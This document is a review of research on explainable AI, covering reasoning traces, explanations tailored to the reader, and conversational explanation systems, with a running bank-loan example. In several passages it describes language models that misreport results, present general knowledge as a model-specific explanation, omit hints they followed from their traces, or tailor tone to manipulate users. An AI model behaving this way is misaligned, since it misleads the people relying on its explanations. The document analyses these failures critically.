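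Two of their 15 comparisons did favour two-sided arguments. People who saw them were more accurate than people who saw the answer alone (p = 0.032), and they accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw a one-sided argument (p = 0.017). Neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for 15 tests, but the second is still plausible because it agrees with what Bansal and colleagues found in their pilot.

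In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness — Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) had 80 people check factual claims. Those who read a language model's explanation were about as accurate as those who read search results, and faster, but they relied on the explanation too much when it was wrong. Seeing the case for and against each claim reduced this overreliance but didn't make people significantly more accurate than search results did.

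The value of two-sided arguments also depends on how often the model is wrong. If the rates in the table stayed the same for a model that was right 90% of the time, people who saw traces would be right 73% of the time and those who saw two-sided arguments 66%. The second group would catch more wrong answers, but they would also reject more right ones, and there would be far more right answers to reject. These figures aren't forecasts, because real users would probably trust such a model more. A hospital might still accept the lower accuracy if following one wrong answer did more harm than ignoring several right ones.

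Participants' sense of what helped them was misleading. The one-sided argument was the most popular, and 83% of responses rated it helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards. Only 56.5% rated the trace helpful in this way. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged correctly 56% of the time, compared with 67% when they found it unhelpful. A trace that seems confused may be a useful warning, which a company could remove by tidying its traces to please users.

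### Spotting errors in the reasoning

Reading a trace critically helps only if people notice its faults. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed 800 people one example each, consisting of a picture, a short description and a model's moral verdict on the situation, with the reasoning behind it. The researchers had left the reasoning intact in some examples and damaged it in one of three ways in the others. They asked each person whether the reasoning contained an error.

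| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| A step left out | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| A contradiction added | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| An invented detail added | 66.3% | 2.22 |

People noticed most contradictions and inventions but missed most omissions. In a separate check of six models, omissions were also the most common fault in the reasoning the models produced naturally. Confident wording, such as "it is evident that", made people less likely to report an error but didn't change how much they said they trusted the model.

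Moral verdicts seldom have a right answer that everyone accepts, so this study measures how well people read the reasoning, not whether they reach correct conclusions. Park and colleagues also asked directly about errors, which probably made people more alert than they would be at home. A careful reader could see that a step was missing in this experiment, but when a model follows a hint and leaves it out of the trace, the remaining argument may have no gap.

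In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. Adding an explanation made them rely more on the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, as in the study by Bansal and colleagues five years earlier. But they relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

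Sources fit the verification argument well, because a reader can open one and check whether it supports the answer. Contradictions show that something is wrong, though not which answer is right, and a reader can notice them without knowing the subject. Developers could make existing contradictions easier to see, for example by having the model generate several answers and showing the user where they disagree.

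A source protects readers from errors only if they check it. Ibrahim and colleagues describe lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. Looking up any one of them would have exposed the problem in minutes.

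## Does it help to fit the explanation to the person?

The lawyers who cited invented cases had the training to look them up, but Lucie may need to find a mistake in her credit score without any training in credit scoring. Most of the experiments so far ignored such differences and gave everyone in a group the same explanation. In a tailored explanation, the system or its designer instead chooses the content or form to fit a particular person's knowledge, purpose or traits.

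### One refusal, four readers

Suppose the bank lends to people who score at least 600, and four people want to know why Lucie's 550 led to a refusal. The bank could write to each of them:

- To Lucie: "You scored 550 and we lend from 600. Two late card payments counted most against you. Without them you would have scored 630. If they aren't yours, call us and we will correct your file and score you again."
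- To the clerk handling her file: "The refusal depends on two late payments, both reported by one card company. Confirm that the account is hers. If it isn't, delete them and rescore the application."
- To an outside auditor: "The bank refused 31% of applicants under 30 and 22% of older ones. Ignoring late payments in every file narrows the gap from nine points to four."
- To a developer: "This applicant's tax return and payslips show different incomes, which never happened in the training data. Five retrained copies of the model scored her between 540 and 615."

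All four explanations could be true of the same refusal, but they barely overlap because each reader has a different purpose and needs different facts. The developer, for instance, is looking for a fault in the model rather than in Lucie's file.

Expertise mostly affects the wording and the amount of detail. If Lucie were a credit analyst, she would still need to know about the late payments and the 630, but the bank could write "two 30-day delinquencies" and add figures for the smaller factors. An auditor in her first week would still need the refusal rates, with a sentence on how the bank calculated them.

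The division isn't exact. Weld and Bansal point out that expertise also affects which foils people think of, so an ethicist checking a system for fairness might ask about more complicated foils than a data scientist would.

### What the system has to find out

Role is the easiest basis for tailoring explanations, because the bank knows from the login whether the user is a customer or a clerk. But role is only a rough guide to what someone wants and knows, since one clerk may have 20 years' experience and another two weeks'.

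To fit an explanation to a person, a system has to test or infer what that person knows. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) proposes inferring this from a memory of past interactions with the same user. In its example, a household robot puts a birthday cake on the patio, and its owner asks why. She knows that the icing has to stay cool, so she probably expected the cake to be in the fridge. She may not know that it is too big to fit, or that the weather has turned cold. The robot searches its memory for signs that she already knows each fact behind its decision, then mentions the one most likely to be new to her. Model reconciliation, the method for correcting a user's picture of a planning task, also requires an estimate of what the user knows before it can start.

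Bayes' rule is a standard way to turn such signs into a probability. If $K$ means that the owner knows a fact and $E$ is something the robot has observed, then

$$P(K \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid K)\,P(K)}{P(E \mid K)\,P(K) + P(E \mid \text{not } K)\,P(\text{not } K)}$$

Suppose the robot initially assigns a 50% probability to her knowing that it is cold outside, and then sees her take a coat from the cupboard. If people who know about the cold take a coat 40% of the time and people who don't know take one 5% of the time, the probability that she knows rises to 0.2/0.225, or 89%. The robot should then talk about the size of the fridge. But if she was only moving the coat to reach the vacuum cleaner, the robot will not tell her that it is cold, which is the one fact she needed.

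Personality is harder still. Psychologists measure it with questionnaires, which few bank customers would fill in just to have a loan decision explained. *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), Conati and colleagues' study of a tutoring program, notes that software can also detect some traits from the way people use it. Either way, designers usually have to turn a continuous score into two or three groups. A later study of the same program divided people by conscientiousness at 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, which put people just above and just below 5.5 in different groups even though they are hardly different.

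### What would count as evidence

Tailoring explanations to different groups is worthwhile only if the best version for one group is worse for another. To show that, researchers have to give both versions to both groups, because two groups can respond differently to an explanation without each needing its own. Suppose novices understand 40% of a technical explanation and 60% of a plain one, while experts understand 70% and 75%. The groups differ a lot, but both understand the plain version better, so the bank should give it to everyone.

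Much of the evidence about expertise doesn't directly test whether fitting explanations to people helps. In *The Who in XAI* (2024), Ehsan, Passi and colleagues compared people with and without a background in AI. Participants watched robots carry out a task and saw three kinds of explanation. One kind listed only the robot's numerical ratings of its possible actions, with no reason for preferring one action to another. Both groups trusted the numbers too much. People with AI training associated numbers with logical thinking and expected them to be useful for finding faults, even when they couldn't tell what these numbers meant. Some people without training thought the robot was intelligent because they couldn't understand the numbers.

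The study suggests that experts and non-experts both need protection from numerical explanations, though for different reasons. A designer might have expected numbers to suit experts and put off everyone else. The study measured perceptions, so it can't show which explanation would have helped either group predict what the robot would do.

There is some evidence that knowledge affects who benefits from explanations. Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, cite an experiment by Schaffer and colleagues in which explanations of an AI's suggestions in a decision game helped only the players who were bad at the game. That is a reason to offer explanations to novices first, but it doesn't show that good players would have gained from a different explanation.

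### Writing for a role

The best argument for fitting explanations to people's roles is still the example of the four letters, since an auditor can't do her job with Lucie's letter. The experiments have mostly measured which explanations people prefer, which is weaker evidence. Bahel and colleagues describe a study of a simulated system for managing a speech impairment, in which patients preferred less detailed explanations and clinicians preferred more detailed ones, but these preferences don't show who understood more.

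*Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) describes COMPASS, a system that adapts explanations to the reader's role and state of mind. It uses a language model to explain plans for teams of robots and people on building sites and farms. COMPASS sorts readers into AI experts, finance or administrative staff, and non-experts. It then picks a level of detail, a tone and a format, and writes these choices into the model's instructions.

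To make each choice, COMPASS counts how often readers in that role have accepted and rejected explanations with that option. After $a$ acceptances and $r$ rejections, it gives the option the value

$$u = 5 + 15\,\kappa\left(\frac{a+1}{a+r+2}\right)^{0.88}$$

The fraction estimates the chance that the next reader will accept the explanation. $\kappa$ is 1 if the option suits the reader's current attention and understanding, 0.75 if it partly suits them and 0.5 if it doesn't. In a demonstration, AI experts had accepted paragraph explanations 29 times and rejected them 8 times, which gives an estimated chance of 77% and a value of 16.9 when $\kappa$ is 1. After more feedback, the counts were 34 acceptances and 57 rejections. The estimated chance fell to 38% and the value to 11.3, so COMPASS switched to a step-by-step list.

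COMPASS can't observe attention directly, so it averages the values of $\kappa$ over an estimate of how attentive the reader is. Suppose the estimate gives a 70% chance that an engineer is tired, and long texts suit only alert readers while short ones suit only tired readers. The average $\kappa$ is 0.65 for a long text and 0.85 for a short one. If readers have accepted both equally often, COMPASS will choose the short one. The estimate has to come from a separate program, which Vázquez and colleagues assume is available. They demonstrated the switch for a tired expert in a scenario but didn't test it on tired people.

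A more basic problem is that COMPASS optimises for acceptance. If readers accept short, friendly explanations that teach them nothing, it will learn to produce more of them. This is a real danger because earlier experiments found that people's ratings of an explanation often don't predict how much it helped them.

Vázquez and colleagues asked 32 people to rate explanations. Each person rated one written for their role, then chose the detail, tone and format they wanted and rated a second version. For the building site, 21 of the AI experts' 45 ratings went up and 10 went down. Among non-experts, 16 of 39 went up and 13 went down. For the four people in finance and management, 3 of 12 went up and 7 went down, though all their first ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5 and had little room to rise. Because the second version followed people's stated choices, the ratings measure how much people liked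 what they had asked for and don't test how well COMPASS could guess it.

In a separate test, five computer scientists read 72 explanations and tried to identify the intended readers. They were right 49.8% of the time for the building site and 62.4% for the farm. Guessing among the three roles would give 33%. They did worst on texts for non-experts, recognising 37% and 23% of them respectively.

The design of the texts made this test hard. The 72 texts covered every combination of role, detail, tone and format, so half of those meant for non-experts had a formal, technical tone. The instructions also called for the same content for every reader, including an explanation of the "Pareto front", the set of plans whose cost can't fall without lowering the chance of success. Vázquez and colleagues suspect that such technical terms made texts seem written for AI experts. COMPASS mostly changed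 the wording, but a finance manager and a robotics engineer have different purposes and probably need different facts.

### Matching explanations to personality

The most direct experiments on tailoring explanations concern personality, although the argument for tailoring to personality is weaker. Conati's tutoring program teaches students to solve problems such as colouring a map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. It gives hints, such as suggesting a tool the student hasn't used yet, and offers up to six pages on why and how it chose each hint.

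*Toward Personalized XAI* found that students with a low need for cognition, meaning they don't much enjoy hard thinking, paid less attention to a program's explanations. Students low in conscientiousness learned more when the program offered explanations, but highly conscientious students didn't benefit. Students low in both traits therefore seem to need the explanations but pay less attention to them.

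Bahel and colleagues redesigned the program for those students. The first page of the explanation opened automatically beside the hint. If a student tried to close it within 27 seconds, a message described the value of reading it and asked whether she was sure. They chose 27 seconds because it was the median time that students with a high need for cognition had spent on the explanations in the earlier study.

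They recruited 39 students who were low in both traits and analysed 36, of whom 20 used the new version and 16 the old one.

| | New version | Old version |
|---|---|---|
| Students who opened pages beyond the first | 14 of 20 | 3 of 16 |
| Average time looking at explanations, per hint | 34 seconds | 7 seconds |

Students with the new version also learned significantly more and felt that they understood the hints better. Few other experiments have found that tailoring improves anything more important than satisfaction. Bahel and colleagues cite one by Hostetter and colleagues, who gave students using a tutoring program different one-sentence reasons for following its advice, depending on whether the students cared more about learning or about finishing quickly. This also improved learning.

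But Bahel and colleagues didn't test the new version on anyone else. It might have helped every student, in which case there would be no need to fit the program to personality. The earlier finding about conscientious students is a reason to doubt this, but only an experiment that includes them could settle it. The pages were the same in both versions, so the experiment shows the value of putting an explanation in front of people who wouldn't look for it, but doesn't test whether writing it differently for them helps.

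More reading didn't always mean more learning, either. Two students with the old version spent far longer than anyone else on the later pages, at 171 and 227 seconds per hint, and both learned very little. Students with the new version looked at the first page for roughly 5 to 40 seconds the first few times it appeared, but for 5 seconds or less by the fourth.

Outside tutoring, the evidence for fitting explanations to users' traits is poor. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024), Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues had 149 people use a system that flagged inappropriate comments and explained its decisions. They examined whether many user characteristics were related to how well people understood the system. Only age and openness to experience affected actual understanding, and they question whether it is worth personalising explanations by such fine-grained characteristics.

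In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025) also found little effect of personality. Their 845 participants rated fictional films, gave opinions on topics such as school uniforms, or judged how likely defendants were to reoffend. Each person saw AI-generated text in a neutral tone, then the same content again, usually in a different tone such as formal or humorous. The researchers tested whether any of five personality traits correlated with the effect of each tone. Across the three experiments, none of the roughly 150 combinations of trait, tone and measure showed a significant correlation. Each group had only 35 to 74 people, so the tests could have missed weak correlations.

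For the films, the older people were, the more a formal tone raised their interest and the more a romantic one lowered it, with correlations of 0.31 and −0.31. Age accounts for only about 10% of the variation in each effect, so a system that chose a tone by age would often choose badly. Okoso and colleagues also cite a study of voice assistants in which older people preferred a casual style.

### Happier users, worse decisions

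Recommender systems can also tailor explanations to a person's tastes, for example by mentioning a favourite actor. Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, tested whether this helps people choose well. Participants rated a film or camera from its explanation, tried it or read reviews of it, and rated it again. An explanation worked if the two ratings matched, even if both were low, such as 2 out of 7, because the participant could tell from it that she wouldn't enjoy the film. If she gave the film 6 before watching it and 3 afterwards, the explanation had misled her.

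Tintarev and Masthoff expected personalised explanations to do better on this measure, but the explanations did worse. People may still have been more satisfied with them. Their earlier experiment, *The Effectiveness of Personalized Movie Explanations*, had found no significant difference. One possible reason is that a favourite actor's name raises a viewer's hopes without telling her much about the film. Because these explanations described the product rather than the recommender, the results concern the quality of people's decisions, not how well they understood an AI system.

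Tintarev and Masthoff cite an experiment in which people were more likely to choose a house when the arguments for it matched their priorities, such as a good location. The researchers couldn't find out whether those people would have liked living there. A study that measures only acceptance can't show whether fitted explanations help people choose well.

### Choosing when to explain

A system can also vary when it shows an explanation. *Less or More* (Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a simulated smartwatch. The 44 participants watched videos of everyday activities and accepted or dismissed an AI's suggestions, such as opening a running playlist. One version always showed a short explanation listing the person's likely goal, activity, location and a nearby object. An adaptive version showed it automatically only when the AI's confidence was low, and otherwise hid it behind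 a button.

People were less satisfied with the AI's suggestions in the adaptive version than in the one that always showed the explanation, and their acceptance rate was about six percentage points lower. Thirty participants complained about the extra effort. The lower acceptance rate isn't necessarily a fault, because the researchers deliberately included suggestions the AI was unsure about, which made up half the total, and didn't report whether people rejected the right ones.

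The adaptive version responded to the AI's confidence, not to the user, so the result doesn't count against tailoring explanations to a person. It does fit another reading of the tutoring experiment, that many people may benefit from seeing a short explanation without asking for it, whatever their personality. Only 7 of the 16 students with the old version ever opened an explanation. But one participant in the smartwatch study wouldn't want to stop and read while driving, and a watch can detect driving much more reliably than conscientiousness.

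### When the system is wrong about the person

Tailoring can do harm if the system misjudges people. Suppose that 30 in every 100 students are low in both traits, as in Bahel and colleagues' recruitment pool, and that the pushier explanations raise those students' test scores by 10 points but lower everyone else's by 5. If the system classified every student correctly, it would raise the class average by 3 points. If it classified each student correctly only 70% of the time, it would give the pushier explanations to 21 students who need them and 21 others, whose scores would fall without their knowing why. The average would then rise by about 1 point.

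People may also receive different explanations of the same decision. If Lucie applies for a joint mortgage with her partner Sam, the bank might tell her about the late payments and tell him only that their income was too low, because it expects him to lose interest in a longer letter. Both statements could be true, but Sam can't challenge a late payment he hasn't heard about. If thousands of customers get different reasons, they will also find it harder to compare letters and notice if the bank is treating some of them unfairly. The bank could reduce this risk by keeping one full record of each decision, basing every version on it and letting customers read all of it.

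Fitting explanations to people also means collecting information about them. Vázquez and colleagues mention estimating a reader's attention from eye-tracking and heart-rate measurements. This might be acceptable on a building site, but a lender whose app showed that Lucie was tired, anxious or careless could use that information to score her. Fitting an explanation to her role requires almost no new data, and fitting it to what she already knows requires only a short question. Fitting it to her personality requires the most data and has the least evidence behind it outside tutoring, so it would be the hardest for a bank to defend.

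The same methods can also help a company persuade people without informing them. In an experiment by Okoso and colleagues on controversial topics, people agreed less with an argument in a humorous tone than with the same argument in a neutral, formal or authoritative tone. They also cite research in which advertisements were more persuasive when a language model had matched them to people's personalities. A bank that wanted fewer complaints could find out which customers tend to appeal and send them the letters most likely to discourage them from appealing. Weld and Bansal ask whether an explanation system should exploit human limitations or protect people from them, and a system with information about each customer's limitations could do either much more effectively.

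Participants seemed aware of this. When Okoso and colleagues asked how they felt about an AI adjusting its tone, 61 mentioned possible manipulation or bias, the most common concern. The researchers suggest showing people why the system chose a tone and letting them switch back to a neutral one. These measures protect only people who notice the tone, so a bank should also test each version on decisions it knows to be wrong. If a tailored letter makes customers less likely to challenge those decisions, the bank should stop using it, even if customers like it.

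## Does it help to let the person ask questions?

A bank that tailors its letter has to guess what Lucie wants to know. It could instead give her a short answer and let her ask for more. Weld and Bansal propose this to resolve the conflict between short explanations and faithful ones. If the reader can keep asking, no single answer has to contain everything, and she chooses which details to add. They link this to the philosopher Paul Grice's rule of conversation that a speaker should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. A letter can't do that for every reader, but in a conversation people's questions show what they need.

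Letting people ask questions does more to keep explanations short than to make them accurate. Every short answer can still misdescribe the system, and asking another question won't necessarily expose the mistake. People also ask only about what occurs to them, and a pneumonia patient is unlikely to ask whether her asthma lowered her predicted risk.

### A conversation about a fish

Weld and Bansal sketch a conversation with a neural network that labels pictures as dogs or fish:

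1. The network correctly labels a picture as a fish.
2. The user asks why, and LIME shows her which parts of the picture counted most.
3. She worries that the network is paying more attention to the background than to the fish, so she asks which training pictures influenced the answer. They contain sea anemones, which fits her worry, but the network also seems to be recognising a clownfish.
4. She removes the background from her picture, submits it again and checks the new label and explanation.

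The training pictures can't show whether the network relies on the clownfish or the anemones, because the two appear together. The edited picture separates them, so if the network still labels it "fish", it didn't need the background in this case. It might still label a dog in front of anemones as a fish, and she would need another picture to rule that out. LIME's explanation was only an approximation, but it gave her a hypothesis to test.

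This is an illustration, and Weld and Bansal don't report building the system. They think a graphical interface would probably work better than typed questions.

### What each question requires

Each kind of follow-up question needs a different computation:

| Follow-up | Example | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Another foil | "Why an indigo bunting rather than a chickadee?" | Explain the gap between the scores for the two labels |
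| More detail | "I only care about women over 50" | Fit an explanation with more terms, or fit one to that group alone |
| The evidence | "What made you believe this?" | Estimate how much each training case influenced the output |
| The smallest change | "What would have got me the loan?" | Search for the nearest altered input that changes the output |
| A corrected input | "One of those late payments isn't mine" | Correct the input and run the system again |

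The answers aren't equally reliable. Running SmartCredit on Lucie's corrected file gives her exact new score. A search for the smallest change can confirm that a particular change works, but it may miss a smaller one, because 11 facts about an applicant with ten possible values each make 100 billion combinations to try. To measure a training picture's influence exactly, engineers would have to retrain the network without it, so they usually estimate the effect with a method called influence functions. Answers about foils and details often rely on simplified models such as LIME's and share their faults.

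Weld and Bansal also want people to be able to correct the system during the conversation. This is easy with the pneumonia graphs because they are the model itself. But if Lucie corrects a simplified account of SmartCredit, the bank has to work out which of the network's 150,000 weights to change, and many changes could match her correction. Weld and Bansal doubt that anyone will find a general method for this.

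### Looking things up

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that answers typed questions about any model trained on tabular data. In one example, a user asks what a diabetes model predicts for patients over 30, and what would happen if their body mass index (BMI) rose by 10. A language model translates the question into a short program, which selects those patients, runs the model, raises their BMI and runs it again. The share predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%. The user can then ask about "these people" without describing them again.

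When a user asks which features matter, TalkToModel runs SHAP and several versions of LIME and chooses the most faithful explanation. It tests each explanation by slightly changing the features ranked highest, and gives a better score the more the prediction changes.

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular dashboard, on which people click through charts. Each participant answered five questions with each tool.

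| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Health workers (45): questions attempted | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Health workers: attempted answers that were right | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Machine-learning professionals (13): questions attempted | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine-learning professionals: attempted answers that were right | 62.5% | 100% |

The health workers got 79% of the questions right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard, with unattempted questions counted as failures. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 with the dashboard. Of the health workers, 73% said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future. Only 54% of the professionals agreed, although they had made no mistakes with it. One professional reported almost always preferring to look at the data.

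These are large improvements, but the task was to look things up. A typical question was whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient. Someone could type in the question and copy the answer without being able to predict what the model would do for the next patient. Nearly half of the health workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions that required several clicks in the right order. The study therefore shows that conversation makes explanations easier to find. It didn't test whether people understood the model better afterwards, or could tell when it was wrong.

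### Learning and deciding

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested how such answers affect people's decisions. Their 306 participants judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. The others could also explore five kinds of explanation, through a dashboard or one of three conversational assistants. Two assistants offered set questions on buttons, and one of these also referred to the reasons people had given for their first decision. The third used the language model GPT-4 and accepted any typed question.

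The table shows what people did when they and the AI disagreed at first, as averages for each group.

| Group | Switched when the AI was right | Kept their answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Buttons | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Buttons, with the person's own reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 11% | 63% |

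Every interface made people more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one, a form of overreliance. The GPT-4 group did this significantly more than the dashboard group. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, and every group would have done better by always accepting the advice. The GPT-4 group took the longest, averaging 62 minutes, compared with 22 for people who saw only the advice.

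The paper's abstract reports that conversation improved understanding compared with the dashboard, but the paper's test of that hypothesis did not support it. On the one objective measure of understanding, the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the groups with other interfaces. That measure is questionable. He et al. asked people which three facts had most influenced their own decision, then compared the answers with SHAP's ranking for the AI, so someone who saw what the AI was relying on and sensibly ignored it would get a low score. The evidence for overreliance is stronger, although the AI was wrong on only about three of the ten applications, so each person had few chances to resist bad advice.

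In a smaller experiment, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, 2026) had 42 people predict bicycle rentals with an additive model whose graphs they could see. The researchers had trained the model on too little data, so it made visible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. Some participants could question a language model about the graphs, while others had a fixed page of questions and answers. The researchers removed both forms of help before the final test, so that it measured what people had learned rather than what they could look up.

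Participants' errors averaged about 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model. They answered 48% of questions about the model's behaviour correctly (guessing would give 20%) and located its mistakes 33% of the time (guessing would give 17%). Neither kind of help made a difference to any of these results, but the groups were so small that a moderate benefit could have gone undetected. Participants also used the help only modestly, so they might not have used a better assistant much either.

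Conversation with a person did help. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023), people who discussed explanations of image classifiers with a human expert improved on an objective test of how well they understood them, while people who read about them alone didn't. Unlike a program that waits for questions, an expert can notice a misunderstanding that the listener hasn't asked about.

### When a language model writes the answer

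Older conversational systems could answer only the questions their designers had planned for. A large language model can interpret almost any wording, but it can also write an answer without consulting the system it is explaining. Suppose Lucie asks whether closing an old credit card would raise her score. A language model trained on thousands of articles about credit could give sensible general advice and present it as an explanation of SmartCredit's scoring, though SmartCredit may treat old cards differently. Lucie could not tell from the wording where the answer came from.

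Running the right computation first doesn't fully prevent this. *MetaExplainer* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-stage system. A language model translates the question into a formal statement and chooses a type of explanation. Ordinary programs such as SHAP then compute the explanation, and a second language model turns the results into prose.

The abstract reports 70% faithfulness, but that figure describes SHAP's output in the second stage. The finished text scored 25% on an automatic measure of how well the computed results supported it. The 25% figure matters more because users read the finished text.

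One of the paper's own examples shows that an answer can contradict the prediction it is meant to explain. The question concerns a 55-year-old man with a BMI of 18 who was predicted to have diabetes. The answer gives two rules: a BMI of 32.25 or less means no diabetes, and one above 37.05 means diabetes. By the first rule, he should not have been predicted to have diabetes. The person asking is also told that no record fully matches the question, but not that all the patients in the data were women.

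Chari and colleagues asked 20 students and researchers who work with AI to rate such explanations. Overall, 67% of ratings were positive, but the paper's table counts neutral answers as satisfied. Even so, only 33% were confident in the system and only 33% liked using it for decisions, while 93% wanted to know more about what the AI had done. These ratings don't show whether anyone understood the diabetes model or noticed a contradiction like the one above.

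### Tying the answer to a computation

A stricter design keeps the language model away from the results. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, describe an assistant for a heart-disease model that works like this:

1. A doctor asks what the model predicted for patient 42 and which features contributed most.
2. The language model picks two functions from a list of 20, one for the prediction and one for SHAP scores, and writes a sentence stating what it is about to retrieve.
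3. A separate program runs both functions on the heart-disease model.
4. The results appear in a template that people wrote in advance, next to the names of the functions.

The language model never sees the results, so it can't misreport them. This also keeps patients' records from the company that runs it. But the assistant can't summarise a result or comment on whether a risk is unusually high. TalkToModel also fills in templates to avoid misreporting results. A looser design could let the language model write freely and then check every number against the computed output, but that check wouldn't catch a false explanation linking two correct numbers.

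None of these designs guarantees that the program answers the question the person asked. In tests on three datasets, TalkToModel's best language model produced exactly the intended program for 64% to 77% of questions. This fell to between 24% and 51% for questions that combined operations in unfamiliar ways. Some of the other programs may have been equivalent to the intended one, but a wrong program can still run and return a correct answer to a different question. In the user study, the system failed to resolve only six of more than 1,000 requests, but it may have misinterpreted some of the others.

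The best protection is for the bank's assistant to say in plain words what it computed. If Lucie asks what would happen if she earned more, it could reply, "I raised the income on your payslips by £3,000 and left your tax return unchanged. Your score would be 565." She can then see that it changed only one of her two income figures, and ask it to change both. If no available function can answer her question, the assistant should tell her so.

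Five people with healthcare backgrounds tried Barbu and colleagues' assistant and a dashboard with the same model and explanation methods. They found the assistant easier to start with, but the dashboard let them see one patient's explanation beside the model's general behaviour. All three who gave interviews wanted both in one tool. Five people are too few to compare accuracy. A combined tool would suit Lucie too, since she could look through a list of what the bank holds on her and think of questions she would otherwise have missed.

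### What people check

A conversation protects people from a misleading answer only if they question it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges from real conversations with ChatGPT and other assistants. When an assistant made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user stayed on the subject, 28.7% of users' replies questioned it. Some asked for support ("What is your source?" or "Are you sure?") and others disputed the answer. The other replies continued without visible doubt.

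The assistants often sounded as if they had evidence. The researchers' program classed about 32% of their answers as appealing to research, experts or another authority, but only 1.3% contained a written web address. A small manual check suggests that about two thirds of those classifications were right, which would lower the 32% to about 21%. The saved conversations had also lost some sources that users could originally see, so the gap between appeals and sources was probably smaller.

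Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five suitable exchanges, people questioned more than 70% of answers. These conversations were more common when people wanted technical help or information than when they wanted help with writing. This may be partly because technical advice often fails visibly when someone tries it. Lucie would get no such sign that an explanation of a credit score was wrong.

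The records don't cover whether people opened a source or checked an answer elsewhere, so 28.7% may understate how much they checked. But "Are you sure?" goes back to the same system that made the claim, and a language model can repeat its mistake in more confident terms. Asking to run SmartCredit on a changed file produces new evidence. Most of these conversations weren't about explaining an AI system, and people may question a loan refusal more closely than a recipe.

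An assistant might ask Lucie which foil she has in mind so it can give her a useful answer, but being asked questions can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested clarifying questions with 180 people making everyday choices, such as buying a smart lock that someone could install within a week. Two of every three recommendations broke one of the stated requirements. People whose assistant had asked about their preferences felt better understood, but they spent less time reviewing its recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were especially likely to accept a fault in a part of the decision that the questions had covered. The recommendations they received also matched their stated preferences, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal answer.
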